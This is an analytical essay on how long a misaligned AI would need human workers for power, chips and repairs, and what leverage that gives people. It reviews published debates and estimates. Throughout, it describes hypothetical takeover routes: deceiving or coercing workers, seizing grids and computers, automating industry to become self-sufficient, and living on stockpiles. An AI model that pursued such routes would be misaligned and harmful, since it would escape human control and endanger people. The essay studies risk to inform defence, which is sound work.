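# How long a misaligned AI would depend on human workers, and what people could do with that time

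## The argument that AI would need people only for a time

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computer chips and electricity, and it needs human workers to build and repair the chips and the power stations. An AI system that turned against its makers would at first depend on those workers too. People who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how long that dependence would last and what people could do in that time.

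The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might seek power, because money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not humans survive. To get there, the AI would need collaborators, who are any people whose work serves its aims, whether they are willing, hired, deceived or coerced. They could include a general who knowingly changes sides, or a technician who repairs an electrical transformer for an ordinary wage without knowing who benefits.

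Because the AI needs this work, the people who do it have some leverage, which depends on how much the AI would lose if they refused to work, compared with how much they would lose themselves. If a strike by grid engineers would black out the AI's data centres and cost each striker a month's pay, the engineers have a lot of leverage. They have less if the AI can replace them within a day, or if its armed allies would shoot anyone who walks out.

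Many writers expect this leverage to be temporary. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. AI systems need human work now, both to keep running and to grow in number.
2. Robots and automated industry will come to do all of that work.
3. People have leverage over a misaligned AI only while it needs their work.
4. Therefore people's leverage will end once robots and automated industry do the work.

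The period of dependence is the time when a misaligned AI still needs human work to survive or grow. The argument arose partly from comparisons with conquerors who won with the help of local allies and then subjugated those allies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that the conclusion matters less than it appears to. Hardly anyone denies that AI needs human work today. The premise about leverage is close to true by definition, since refusing to do work the AI does not need would not hurt it. (People could still fight, sabotage machines or build a rival AI, but those attacks do not depend on anyone's job.) The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that machines will come to do all the work. That premise gives no date, and it is partly a prediction about what people will choose to build. The four steps also leave open how much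 people could obtain while the AI still needed them, and whether they could keep it afterward.

### From sudden death to self-sufficiency

In the best-known early version of the argument, the AI depends on people for almost no time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, claimed that a powerful enough mind with even a modest channel to the outside world would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His example was nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules. The AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that turn such orders into proteins, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds artificial bacteria that copy themselves using sunlight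 and elements from the air. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, and wrote that losing to it looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. In this scenario, the AI needs people to fill the orders and mix the proteins, but they don't know enough about what they are doing to refuse.

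Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, answered on 16 May 2023 with an essay called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). He pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. He argued that killing everyone in a society like the present one would be "suicide for the TAI", because nobody would be left to run the power stations, repair broken parts or replace the chips, which wear out within years. The supply chain for new chips also depends on know-how in engineers' heads.

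Heninger considers four objections to his own argument. One is that an AI clever enough to kill everyone might also be clever enough to run the grid and the chip factories alone. He answers that it might, but it could not be confident of this without trying, and an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human hands would greatly reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a particular trade.

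Heninger accepts that the AI might practise before it struck, but thinks people would detect this much more easily than lies about its goals. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but chip-making and the upkeep of a private electric grid are hard to hide. He adds that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that make copies of themselves). He considers this an obviously dangerous request.

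This is the weakest of his replies, because it assumes that people would see automated chip-making as a warning sign, when they may well see it as good business. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI could disempower humanity, describes a scenario in which a secretly hostile coalition of AI systems persuades a laboratory to let it build helpful robots and put them to work across the economy. The results are profitable and impressive, and many people are in favour. In this account, the hard part of killing humanity is automating the economy first, because the coalition does not want to inherit an economy that relied on the manual workers it has killed. An AI on this path can openly practise every skill it will need, with its customers' encouragement.

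The third objection Heninger considers is that an AI could enslave the skilled workers, or persuade them perfectly, until it had learned their skills. He agrees that it could if it won over all of the relevant people, but says this seems significantly harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group in one place. How reassuring this is depends on how many people the AI needs and how far apart they live.

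The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it dooms itself. Heninger replies that the view he criticises assumes an AI with long-term goals, and survival helps with nearly all of those. An AI without long-term goals would fall outside his argument, but it would also have less reason to gather resources and kill everyone. He grants that an AI might still kill others and then itself, as some people do.

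A reader who commented on the essay on the AI Impacts site granted that a power-seeking AI would need an Earth hospitable to humans for more than zero days, and thought it an interesting question how many more. But the reader found the essay little help in answering it, because Heninger had not tried to imagine himself as an AI that faces these obstacles and wants to get past them. If he had, the reader wrote, he would have noticed obvious partial remedies in many places where he overstated the difficulty.

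Readers of the copy on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, gave examples. An AI might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware, use implants to control the fraction of today's workers it needs, or start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and extend the rest. The same reply also conceded to Heninger that the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency for an ambitious AI would probably include keeping some people around, possibly for several human generations.

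Another LessWrong reader objected that the picture of everyone dying at once already assumes an AI that has secured its independence. This is true of *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky has the AI become independent of human infrastructure before it kills everyone. The essay therefore does not refute Yudkowsky, but it does establish that an AI that wants to survive must be able to do without people before it kills them. Any story of extinction has to explain how the AI reaches that point. AI Impacts (2023) put the essay's claim more mildly in its own newsletter, saying that present systems rely too heavily on human-supported infrastructure to cause extinction easily without putting themselves at risk.

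That order of events protects people only from an AI that plans ahead. Another comment on LessWrong described an outcome closer to a nuclear meltdown than to a nuclear war. In this scenario, a system acting out the part of a villain seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, and does enormous harm without having thought through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, the people who could provide it are no longer there. The AI eventually fails, but only after it has killed people.

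By January 2026, the point that Heninger had raised as an objection had become a milestone for forecasters. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed this milestone as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", a term she finds too vague to be worth arguing over. She defines a self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical machinery to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

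Under this definition, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings just to stay switched on, presumably by operating large numbers of robots. They could at first make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient code, which would let more copies run on the same hardware, but Cotra expects these gains to run out. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power sources. To keep going indefinitely, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran short, protection against events such as geomagnetic storms, and new science. Cotra keeps the threshold low by not requiring a self-sufficient AI to be able to train more capable successors, although she expects that it could.

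Under Cotra's definition, an AI that knew how to run every power plant on Earth would still not be self-sufficient if people had kept doing the construction and maintenance and no robots were in place to take over. She considers it an advantage that her milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the systems are good enough, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She writes that anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. AI may also become self-sufficient without anyone being sure of it. She foresees a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd tasks, and nobody can say how hard the remaining workers would be to replace.

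People's leverage could end before or after AI reaches Cotra's threshold. "Indefinitely" is a high standard, and an AI willing to take risks could settle for less, such as enough robots and spare parts to last until it had worked out the rest. Such an AI would stop depending on people before it met her definition. A cautious AI might keep relying on them until well after that, for the reasons Heninger gives about untested skills.

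### Whether people would stay useful

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI that could do without people would not keep them on for their usefulness. They make this case in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They grant that people are useful for many things, but say people are the best means to almost none of them. Human helpers would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. They cite chess, where a human-AI team beats a human alone but loses to an AI alone, and medicine, where doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI alone. They also respond to the objection that a variety of perspectives is always worth having. They say a superintelligence that wanted variety could design many different AI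 minds, which could differ from one another far more than humans do and use less energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, much as Heninger's reader does, that people who hope to be useful to an AI tend to start with an outcome they would like and then look for reasons why an AI might want it too. They would start with the AI's goal, whatever it is, and look for the most efficient way to reach it. Almost any goal can be reached more efficiently than by maintaining a population of happy, healthy, free people.

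This supports the premise that machines will come to do the work, but more strongly for some kinds of work than for others. Chess and diagnosis depend mainly on judgement, so the record in those fields is a much stronger reason to expect that an AI will soon do without human advice than that it will soon do without electricians. The claim is also about the best means available to a superintelligence, which will change over time. A welder who is already beside a broken pipe may be the best means until somebody builds a robot and gets it to the site. The argument therefore makes it likely that the need for people will end, but it doesn't show when.

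Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is not sure that AI will ever stop needing people. He compared robots with aeroplanes in a published debate, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Human bodies may be similarly hard to match. A cut finger heals, a person can work for decades given the right inputs, and nobody knows how to build such properties into steel and plastic. Lee gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten.

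Lee thinks that enough clever AI systems would probably find a way to manage without people eventually. Cotra replies that the solution need not look like a robot. AI systems in a data centre might direct people and machines in laboratory research that produces small, partly biological devices that copy themselves. This is a less extreme version of Yudkowsky's beaker scenario, and if it is feasible, the limits of mechanical hands matter less. Lee suspects that such a change of technology would itself take decades. One of the main disagreements between Lee and Cotra is how fast a mind far beyond the human level could invent radically new technology.

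### Killing everyone and ruling over people

An AI would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but not to rule over people. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI without robots could kill everyone and perish with them, or become the world's sole ruler by enslaving people. It would need robotic industry that runs independently of humans only if it wanted to rule a world without them.

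Cotra likewise finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold firm control of it before reaching her milestone of self-sufficiency, while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks. They might even become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they need. She warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

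So even a long period of dependence might not give people much leverage. Lee expects the need for human bodies to last far longer than Cotra does, but he also thinks that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace its workers. The AI would make the high-level decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces would carry out its instructions. He hopes that people would not put up with this. If they did, or had no choice, they would have very little leverage, because the AI would need them as much as before but refusing would have worse consequences for them. The four-step argument therefore gives only the latest date at which leverage ends, and a takeover could end it earlier.

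Losing their leverage would not by itself mean that people die, since an AI with no use for them might conceivably leave them alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons to doubt that it would. An AI could use the energy and materials in the living world on top of everything else it takes, and people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. In a companion page on the chance of survival, Yudkowsky and Soares treat scenarios in which AI keeps people alive as niche cases, and extinction as the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI. The two reasons for killing people are weaker while the AI still depends on them, because it would harm itself by killing its workers. The period of dependence is therefore worth studying even for readers who expect it to be short.

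Judging the argument requires answering seven questions, and the answers build on one another. What does an AI still need people to do? How long will it be before machines can do those things, and before enough of the machines have been built? How would a misaligned AI get people to work for it in the meantime, whether by paying, lying or threatening? Whose refusal would hurt it, and whom could it easily replace? Would the people who mattered find out in time what they were working for, and could they afford to stop? If they made a deal with the AI instead, what would make it keep the deal once it no longer needed them? And could people deliberately keep themselves necessary by reserving some of the work for people, at a price that companies and governments would keep paying?

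## Listing what an AI still needs people to do

Estimating how long a misaligned AI would depend on people requires first listing the jobs they do for it. To make the list, an analyst chooses a goal for the AI and then goes through the industries that support it, one layer at a time. For each layer, the analyst asks who does the work, how much of it machines already do, and how long the AI could carry on if the people stopped.

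### Choosing the goal

Which jobs go on the list depends on the AI's goal. Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency combines two goals, staying switched on and making more copies. Replacing worn-out chips is best treated as a separate goal, because it can wait for years, while a failed cooling pump needs repair much sooner. An AI that only had to keep its existing copies running would need electricity, cooling and people to fix faults. To outlast its present chips, it would also need chip factories and their supply chains, and to grow it would need builders as well.

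Building AI data centres takes many workers. Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day at Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of a $500 billion data centre programme called Stargate. Oracle, whose cloud service runs the site's computers for OpenAI, expected nearly 1,700 permanent jobs there and at a nearby expansion. Other figures are much lower. Texas Standard, a radio news programme, put the number at about 300. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57, although one of the site's developers expected more than 100. The true number is uncertain because the counts cover different stages of the project and Oracle was promoting it. Even on Oracle's figure, building the site takes almost four times as many people as running it.

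An AI that stopped expanding could do without builders for a long time, because buildings last. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators, and 27 per cent of those who answered worked in data centres more than 15 years old.

### Running and repairing data centres

The best available estimate of the number of data centre workers comes from Uptime Institute, a firm that advises and certifies data centre operators. Uptime Institute (2020) forecast that data centres worldwide would need the equivalent of nearly 2.3 million full-time staff in 2025, up from about 2.0 million in 2019. The forecast covers more than 230 kinds of job, from design to daily operation, in data centres of every type, so AI accounts for only part of it. It also predates the AI building boom. *Global data center staffing forecast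 2021-2025* (Uptime Institute, 2021) says that AI and automation were unlikely to reduce the need for staff before 2025. Hiring since then gives no sign that this was wrong. In 2026, Donnellan and colleagues found that 53 per cent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier.

Much of the work is manual. Duke Capital Partners' listing for a *Data Center Operations Technician* at the AI company xAI includes repairing servers, mounting new ones in racks, swapping network equipment and fixing faulty fibre-optic links. Engineers at Microsoft Research say that hardware failures are common in large AI installations, and that a conventional repair takes many technicians and from many hours to days.

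Companies are trying to hand some of this work to robots. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by the magazine WIRED, Meta is testing machines that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat components and cut power to equipment. According to tbreak, a technology site that draws on the same reporting, the robots are slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. One worker guessed that a cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80 per cent of some workloads if it worked well, which it does not yet. Engineers in the field expect fully self-maintaining data centres to be many years away.

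Software could take over a data centre's controls sooner than robots could take over its repairs, partly because the obstacle to software control is operators' trust. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators what they would let a properly trained AI system do. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, 31 per cent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and only 16 per cent would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. A misaligned AI that had broken into the control systems would not need permission, so the survey probably understates how much of the control work it could do, though it still could not make physical repairs such as replacing a burnt-out switch.

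How long an unstaffed data centre would keep running depends on its spare equipment. In the same survey, 44 per cent of operators said they usually install a complete duplicate set of power equipment, and another 40 per cent install one unit more than they need. A spare lets the site survive one failure, but if nobody repairs the failed unit, the next failure can shut the site down. Even with staff on hand, 47 per cent of operators had suffered an outage with noticeable effects in the previous three years, and power faults were the most common cause. A reasonable guess is that a well-equipped site would keep running for weeks or months, losing servers one by one, as long as it still had electricity.

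### Electricity and fuel

The power supply might well fail before then. Power stations differ in how much fuel they hold. A gas plant usually burns gas as it comes down the pipeline, while a coal plant keeps a pile that lasts weeks or months. A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries.

Without workers, the power would fail before the stored fuel ran out, because a grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Much of that control is automatic, but crews still have to repair lines after storms and replace failed transformers. A reactor that loses its connection to the grid normally shuts itself down, so one with a year of fuel left could stop in the first week without repair crews.

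Oracle says that two further Stargate sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will run on their own gas-fired plants. These sites will depend less on the people who run the public grid, but they will still need gas wells, pipelines and plant operators. Deloitte, a consultancy, found that data centres and power companies already compete for the same skilled workers, and that job advertisements for power plant operators had risen by more than half.

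### Chips and how long they last

AI Impacts put the lifetime of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at five to seven years. More recently, Donnellan and colleagues found that operators replace their servers after about 41 months on average, compared with 44 months in 2023 and about 36 in 2015. That average is only partly relevant because it covers servers of all kinds, and owners often replace them to get more powerful machines while many of the old ones still work. Some people argue that GPUs would last for decades if an AI kept them cool and free of dust. The evidence is too thin to choose between these figures, and a chip that runs hot at full load all year may wear out sooner than one that an AI is trying to preserve.

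To see how much this uncertainty matters, suppose that chips fail at random and last six years on average. After *t* years the share still working is *e*<sup>−*t*/6</sup>, or half after about four years and a tenth after about fourteen. An AI that could manage on a tenth of its chips would then have about fourteen years before it needed new ones. It would have about seven years if chips lasted three years on average, and about 46 if they lasted twenty. If chips wear out with age instead of failing at random, most of a batch would fail at around the same time, and the AI would have less warning.

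Without workers, chip factories would stop almost at once. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine tasks there. The remaining workers repair and adjust the machines, often at night, which takes very specific knowledge. Cotra thinks a researcher should measure how much of the work is automated at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

### The layers further back

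The chip factories and power stations depend on mines, chemical plants, ships and lorries to supply them. Lee's examples of work that still takes a person include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. He says a robot may do 99 per cent of such a job, but somebody has to be there to do the rest. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, it needs someone at that mine.

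The list also includes robot factories, since an AI would first need people to build the robots that replace human workers. It includes farms, hospitals and police forces too, because workers have to eat and get to work safely. Unlike the other layers, this last one matters to the AI only while it needs workers, so the AI could abandon it once every other layer ran without people.

The data centre figures in the table below come from surveys and job counts. Most of the other entries are judgements based on how each industry works. The times are rough estimates for a case where everyone in a layer stops work at once and the AI keeps its present equipment.

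| Layer | Who does the work | How automated in 2025 and 2026 | How long the AI could go without the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre operation | Electricians, mechanical engineers, technicians and managers; estimates for Abilene run from about 100 to 1,700 people | Software monitors equipment, but Donnellan and colleagues found that 16% of operators would let AI reconfigure it | Weeks or months, if the power lasts |
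| Electricity and fuel | Plant and grid operators, line crews, gas and coal workers | Much of the control is automatic; people do the repairs | Days or weeks on a public grid; years on separate solar panels with batteries |
| Repair of servers and networks | Data centre technicians | TechRepublic reports robot trials at Meta | Months or years, with steadily fewer working machines |
| Chip making | Process engineers, machine technicians, equipment suppliers | Machines probably do most routine steps; people repair and adjust them | Years, until too many existing chips have failed |
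| Mining and materials | Miners, metalworkers, chemical workers | Heavy machinery, some of it driverless, with human repair crews | Months or years, if the AI is not building anything |
| Transport | Drivers, ship crews, dock and warehouse workers | Driverless taxis in some cities; people still move most freight | Days or weeks for fuel; longer for spare parts |
| Robot production | Engineers, assembly workers, parts makers | Fixed robots do much of the work, and people do the tasks around them | Until the robots it already has break down |
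| Food and order | Farmers, shop workers, doctors, police | Farms have many machines, but people run them | Days or weeks, while it still needs workers elsewhere |

An AI that lost all of its human workers would last only until the first failure it could not work around. If the power grid failed after ten days and the AI had no other source of electricity, it could not run, even if its chips would have worked for ten years.

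### The knowledge that workers hold

Without human workers, the AI would lose their knowledge as well as their physical labor. Many workers have tacit knowledge, which is skill they gained from experience and have never written down. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee illustrates this by imagining that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears and the rest of humanity tries to restart the factories with the machines and textbooks left behind. Lee thinks this could well take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very particular, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem. He expects that workers throughout the economy have similar knowledge.

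AI Impacts offers some support for this, reporting that chip engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship and that other organisations have found their expertise hard to copy. The comparison is inexact because a rival usually starts without the original factory and its records, but Lee's survivors would have both.

Cotra gives two replies. The first is that automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable, so companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. The second is that AI systems may become good at learning unfamiliar work in general. If nobody had taught them to run a particular machine, they would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

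How far the training would reach depends on where the profits are. Lee doubts that a chip factory would gain much from replacing its remaining staff, because it would save their wages without necessarily making chips faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that expansion is limited by expertise that is hard to write down. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to capture what their experts know, which supports Cotra's case, but his own case is also stronger because companies with plenty of money and motive have found this difficult so far.

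Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to train AI to make the thousands of components further back in the supply chain. A company might pay to train an AI on the work of a leading chip factory but not on that of a small valve supplier. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots would cover these jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. Her answer for small suppliers therefore depends almost entirely on AI systems learning quickly.

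Even an AI that learned quickly would need working equipment and time. A batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through a factory, so an AI that could judge its methods only by the finished chips would get a handful of attempts a year on each production line. Tests during production and running many lines at once would help, and both are easier while the factory still has its staff.

Lee's scenario is therefore a good test for an AI that loses its workers suddenly, but less useful for one that has had years to watch them, question them and record every setting. Lee acknowledges that much of the routine work may be automated by then and that some AI may hold the information the others need.

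### Living on stockpiles

An AI might not need any of these capacities on the day it lost its workers. It would only need to be confident that it could build them later, and to have enough chips, fuel and spare parts to keep running until then. People who argue this way say that even power stations could go a long time without new fuel if the AI cut off every customer except the data centres. A coal pile that lasts 60 days at normal output contains enough energy for 600 days at a tenth of that output. To make the coal last that long, the AI would have to run a few stations at normal output, leave the rest idle, and find a way to move coal from the idle stations to the running ones.

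On this view, the AI weighs the risk of failing to rebuild what it has lost against the risk that people shut it down or build a rival while it waits. An AI that felt safe would have little reason to act early, because it could earn money online and pay its own server bills indefinitely.

Critics think the stockpiles would be useless within weeks. They expect the grid to collapse within days of losing its workers and generators to break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI unable to power its chips. They also doubt that an AI could seize control by force and keep industry going, because modern factories rely on constant trade and deliveries, and even small disruptions can stop them. They think automating enough of the economy beforehand would take months or years, and some think an AI that skipped this step might need centuries to start producing robots again.

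Defenders of the stockpile view answer with a much smaller example, in which everyone dies and leaves behind one AI as capable as a great human scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The panel can last 30 years. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centres, and each chip they bring back runs another copy of the AI. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The AI cannot make chips yet, but it has decades to learn. It could also settle for a simpler method than today's factories use, such as drawing circuits with a beam of electrons. That method is too slow to be profitable for a company, but an AI could fill warehouses with the machines.

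Some critics who predicted a collapse within weeks were assuming that the AI would run on the grid. They accept that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the kind of AI, especially how much computing power it would need. The defenders assume that one chip is enough for a mind as good as a person's. Today's leading systems run in large data centres, and Oracle puts the planned capacity of the Stargate sites it is developing with OpenAI at more than 5.5 gigawatts. A single AI chip at full load can draw more power than a household solar panel produces in bright sunshine. For an AI that runs in large data centres on a public grid, the critics' estimate of weeks or months is the better one.

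The robots are a weaker point in the example than the electricity. The two surviving robots would have to repair each other's motors, joints and wiring with salvaged parts for decades. The defenders point out that cheap remote-controlled robots can already vacuum a floor and cook a meal, but those tasks are far easier than rebuilding a robot arm, and tbreak describes machines at Meta that still need someone to open the door. An AI that relied on two such robots would probably lose both before it learned to build a third. Its chances would be much better with several thousand robots and a warehouse of spare parts.

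If companies equipped their data centres with solar farms, repair robots and large stores of spare parts for ordinary business reasons, each purchase would also lengthen the time an AI could later operate without human workers.

### Counting the people

Towards the end of her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She says she does not know the real number, and she gives no calculation. Lee does not dispute her guess. He had earlier suggested tens of millions for a different case, his hypothetical AI-run society of workers with cameras and earpieces.

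Only a small part of Cotra's guess can be checked, because data centres are the only layer with a worldwide staff count. If Uptime Institute's forecast of nearly 2.3 million data centre staff is about right, they would make up roughly a tenth of Cotra's total even if that total were only 20 million, and many of them work on things other than AI. Nearly everyone in the total must therefore work in other layers, such as power, chips, mining, transport and food.

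Cotra would like someone to map the whole system needed to sustain an AI population of millions, showing how many people, machines and power stations it takes and how many people could die today without affecting it. Whoever does this would first have to specify the goal and the size of the AI population, then go through each layer of the system job by job, as Uptime Institute did for data centres.

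The next problem is how to count workers in industries that only partly supply AI. Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and sells 1 per cent of its copper to companies that build data centres. Dividing the workforce by share of sales gives ten people. But ten people could not run the mine, and if the AI had no other source of copper, it would need enough workers to keep the mine open. Counting by share measures how much work AI uses now. To find out how many people it would need, the mapmaker would have to estimate the smallest crew that could keep each site running, and check whether other sites or existing stocks could replace that site's output.

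The AI may need more people than it has full-time work for. There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing a post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and in practice five. If robots did 99 per cent of the work at 100,000 mines, substations and ports, but each site still needed one person on hand day and night, the AI would depend on more than 400,000 people, most of whom would have little to do. Cotra and Lee disagree on roughly this point. Cotra finds it plausible that a sizeable AI civilisation with millions of robots would need only thousands of humans for the leftover tasks, while Lee thinks those tasks are too scattered for that.

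A useful count would also record how long it takes to train a replacement for each worker. An AI might talk a stranger through changing a network cable in an afternoon, while a chip engineer's job may take years to learn. Two layers with the same number of workers could differ greatly in how easily the AI could replace them, which affects how far a refusal to work would set it back. Cotra also wants the count repeated over time, because a falling total would show how quickly machines were taking over the work.

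## Estimating how long the need would last

Before an AI could do without people, somebody would have to design machines that can do the remaining jobs, and then there would have to be enough of those machines. Arithmetic helps estimate how long the increase in numbers would take. There is no comparable method for predicting when the first good enough machine will arrive, and most of the disagreement among forecasters is about that date.

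The main quantity in the estimate is the robot doubling time, which is how long robots and other automated machinery take to double in number. At present, people build robots for customers, so the number grows about as fast as customers buy them. If robots could do all the work in robot factories, and in the mines, power stations and parts makers that supply them, they could build more robots without human workers. The doubling time would then depend on how quickly the machinery could make more of itself.

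### Deriving a doubling time

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate how quick that would be. They assume that physical technology stays as it is today, but that cheap and plentiful AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies. Both of their methods give a doubling time of about a year, though they call their note rough.

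The method they trust more starts from factories. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new machinery a year makes the equivalent of itself in one year. If it produced half as much, it would need two. The estimate is therefore the value of the buildings and machines divided by the value they add each year. (The note's summary table inverts this fraction, but the calculation uses it correctly.) For American manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of added value, which works out at about two years.

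Both figures are almost certainly misprints for trillions. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*, a survey of business investment, manufacturers spent $314.3 billion on buildings and equipment in that year alone. The error doesn't affect the answer, because it cancels out when one figure is divided by the other.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. The true doubling time could be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of production. But factories without people could run day and night, and AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

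The time a factory needs to make the equivalent of itself can differ slightly from the time the stock of machines takes to double. If a factory needed two years to make its equivalent and every new machine started work at once, the stock would double in about 1.4 years, because new machines would help to build the next ones. If each machine also took a year to build and install, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the doubling time would go back up to about two years.

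A bigger difficulty is that the method assumes all output goes into new machinery. Manufacturers own $5.4 trillion of capital and invest $314 billion a year, which adds less than 6 per cent a year to their capital, even before subtracting what wears out. Much of their output is food, medicine, cars and other goods that people use, and an AI that still depended on human workers would have to leave much of it for those workers. Mines and power stations, which the calculation excludes, also tend to need more capital than factories for each dollar of output. The one-year figure is therefore a better guide to what a fully automated economy devoted to growth might achieve than to growth in the years before full automation.

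The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots able to do every physical task as well as a person appeared tomorrow. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and it might get twice as much done per hour if an AI directed it as well as the best workers direct themselves. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between about $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

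Davidson and Hadshar consider this too quick for two reasons:

- **New factories cost more than existing ones.** The $100,000 includes a small share of the cost of a factory, which its owner might spread over ten years. If robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and its share of the robot's price would be ten times higher. With a doubling time of two years, the share would be five times higher. A robot would earn $480,000 in those two years, which nearly covers the extra cost even if the factory's share were the whole price.
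- **Building fast is expensive.** A new factory now takes one or two years to build. To double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, which may not be possible at any price.

These corrections lengthen the doubling time from five months to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it, because part of a robot's price pays for human planning and design that AI would do for almost nothing. If that work makes up half the price, the doubling time falls to a year or less.

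The weakest assumption in this method is that a robot at today's price could do a human's job. The robot would also have to last. If each robot could build one more every year but wore out after two years on average, half of the new robots would only replace worn-out ones, and doubling would take twice as long. Davidson and Hadshar write in their main text that the doubling time might be on the order of a year, but at the end of their appendix they write "a few years". They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. A doubling time of one to three years is a fair reading of these estimates.

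Robots have been multiplying much more slowly than that. Davidson and Hadshar put the latest actual doubling at six years, using a count of industrial robots, which are mostly mechanical arms fixed in place in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the trade body that produces that count, has since reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the stock grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate, a doubling takes eight years. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Even if factories scrapped no old robots, the total would reach only about 8 million by the end of 2029.

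The slow growth is a better guide to the pace than the one-year estimate until robots can do the work of their human operators. It does not refute the estimate, because today's robots still need those operators and only a small part of industry makes machines that make machines.

### From a doubling time to a duration

Once a forecaster has a doubling time, the duration depends on how much growth the AI needs:

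*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*G*)

*T* is the time the growth takes, *D* is the doubling time, and *G* is the number of machines needed divided by the number that exist. The base-2 logarithm of *G* is the number of doublings needed. If the AI needs sixteen times as many machines as exist, *G* is 16 and the number has to double four times. That takes 24 years if each doubling takes six years, and four years if each takes one.

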